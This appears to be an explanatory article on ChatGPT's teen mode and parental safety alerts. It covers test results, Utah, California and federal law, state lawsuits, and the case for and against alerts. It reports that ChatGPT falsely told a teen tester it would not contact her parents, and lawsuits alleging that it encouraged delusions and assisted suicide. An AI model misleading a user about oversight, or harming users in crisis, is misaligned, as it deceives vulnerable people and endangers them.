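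The ratio of four alerts to 792 serious prompts isn't a detection rate, because many of the prompts concerned conditions such as psychosis and mania, for which OpenAI promises no alerts, and one alert could reasonably cover many messages. It is more troubling that neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and that no more alerts came as the testers kept discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

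Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, so a teenager's first disclosure could go unnoticed. That would be a serious flaw, but the evidence for it is weak. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories than the new ones, but they had also been linked for longer and were paid rather than free. A better test would be to link several accounts, use them only for homework for a month and then disclose a crisis on each.

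The testers also checked whether ChatGPT would recognize a teenager on an adult's account. Over a week, they used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that ChatGPT never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and it gave advice for that age. OpenAI's system might eventually have detected a teenager, since one of the signals it uses is how old the account is, but even a week is a long delay for a child in crisis.

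ChatGPT's own replies to the serious prompts changed as follows.

| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

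The last row is encouraging because a teenager who takes that advice doesn't need an alert. But fewer replies used urgent wording such as "right now" (78%, down from 88%), and only 13% asked any question, such as whether the teenager was safe, down from nearly all. On prompts about depression, the share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. These changes may not be due to the teenage version, since OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media also did not measure how well its raters agreed.

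Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology and also receives funding from OpenAI, as ABC News notes. Those interests conflict with each other. Its description of the method is detailed enough for others to repeat much of the test.

Faster alerts are possible. When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps built for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. However, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that many of these apps were no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, and that those involving licensed professionals did better. A company with a billion users would need a great many professionals to offer the same service.

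### What the law requires

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that a company presents as therapy or that a reasonable person would take for therapy. It requires them to identify themselves as AI and restricts selling or sharing what users disclose. FOX 13's *How effective can AI be as a mental health resource?* describes this restriction less exactly, as a ban on using personal information. The law does not require anyone to tell a parent, and it largely leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which young people seem to use most.

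The law also gives a company some legal protection if it adopts certain safeguards. Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI* lists safety testing before release, crisis procedures, clinical oversight and continued monitoring. Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist, and Zachary Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, defend this approach partly by arguing that a stricter law could leave people with only riskier, general-purpose chatbots. Their concern is reasonable, but many young people already use ChatGPT because it is on their phone, and protecting the makers of specialized apps does not make ChatGPT safer.

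As signed, another Utah law from 2025, the App Store Accountability Act, requires app stores from May 2026 to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A parent would then know that a child had installed a chatbot, but not what the child discussed with it. The child could also still use a chatbot in a web browser.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Its broad definition of companion chatbots may include some general-purpose ones. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't require companies to notify parents. A newer California law will require OpenAI to turn off certain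 advertising and data settings for teenagers, according to Common Sense Media, which protects them from the company but doesn't alert their parents.

COPPA, the main federal law on children's online privacy, requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It does not cover teenagers. The CHAT Act, a bill Senator Jon Husted introduced in 2025 (unrelated to Utah's campaign), would require companies that offer companion chatbots to link a minor's account to a parent's and tell the parent immediately about any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027.

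President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directs the Justice Department to challenge some of those laws in court and proposes national legislation to override them, with an exemption for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Common Sense Media overstates the order's effect when it says on its campaign page that the order would prevent states from passing their own laws on children's AI safety.

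Ryan McBain, who led the survey, argues for new rules in RAND's July 2026 commentary because lawmakers are still debating social media while millions of adolescents already use AI for their mental health. His argument supports regulating how chatbots respond more than it supports requiring alerts, since a safer reply helps every teenager who asks, including those whose parents don't know about account linking.

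States are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

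### Whether alerts help or harm

An alert can tell parents that a teenager may be in danger even if the teenager never asks for help. Only about one in 14 of the young people discussed in Utah's interviews with bereaved families had ever done so. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm but argues that this is better than staying silent. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely and advocated for Meta's alerts, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm.

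There seems to be no published evidence on whether alerts prevent harm. Neither OpenAI's help page nor Meta's announcement shows how many alerts were sent, how many concerned a real danger or what the parents did. Meta does report making more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025 over posts on Facebook and Instagram, but that figure doesn't show how many people the referrals helped.

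The main argument against alerts is that teenagers may avoid them. A girl who knows that ChatGPT might contact her mother can unlink her account, open another or switch to a different chatbot. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. The closest evidence is the 1997 experiment in which students were less willing to return to a doctor who had not promised confidentiality. Switching could be dangerous, because Mock and colleagues found that some chatbots respond to acute risks much worse than others.

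Teenagers have to agree to link their accounts to a parent's, so those who would most object to an alert may never do so. Alerts are therefore most likely to cover teenagers who are already fairly open with their parents. A parent could insist on linking, but reluctant teenagers are also the most likely to open a second account.

Alerts may also damage trust. ChatGPT told one tester, who was posing as a 16-year-old on a linked account, that it would not contact her parents, even though safety notifications were on. A teenager who believed that, and whose parents then received an alert, would have good reason not to confide in a chatbot again, and perhaps not in a parent. OpenAI could prevent some of this damage by making ChatGPT tell teenagers truthfully when a parent might be alerted.

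For some teenagers, an alert could make things much worse. The suicidal 14-year-old in Common Sense Media's test had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father, and she told ChatGPT that she would be in danger if it contacted him. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert as a failure, but an alert would presumably have gone to the father. OpenAI's help page describes no other adult its reviewers could contact. A teenager can choose which parent to link to, but that helps only if one of them is safe. It would help more to let teenagers name a trusted adult outside the home, as adults already can with Trusted Contact.

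Nobody knows how many teenagers would be in that position. For most families with a safe home, the possible benefit probably outweighs the risk. Before linking accounts, parents should explain what OpenAI can and can't tell them. They also shouldn't assume that no alert means all is well.

An alert still leaves the parent to find out what is wrong. OpenAI advises parents to check in, ask about immediate safety and listen without judgment. If the teenager may be in immediate danger, it advises calling emergency services. Some parents will want to take the chatbot away at once. When Character.AI was about to exclude minors, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that losing access could put some of them at risk of self-harm. That warning concerned teenagers attached to companion chatbots, but a parent who takes away any chatbot should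 stay close to the child afterwards.
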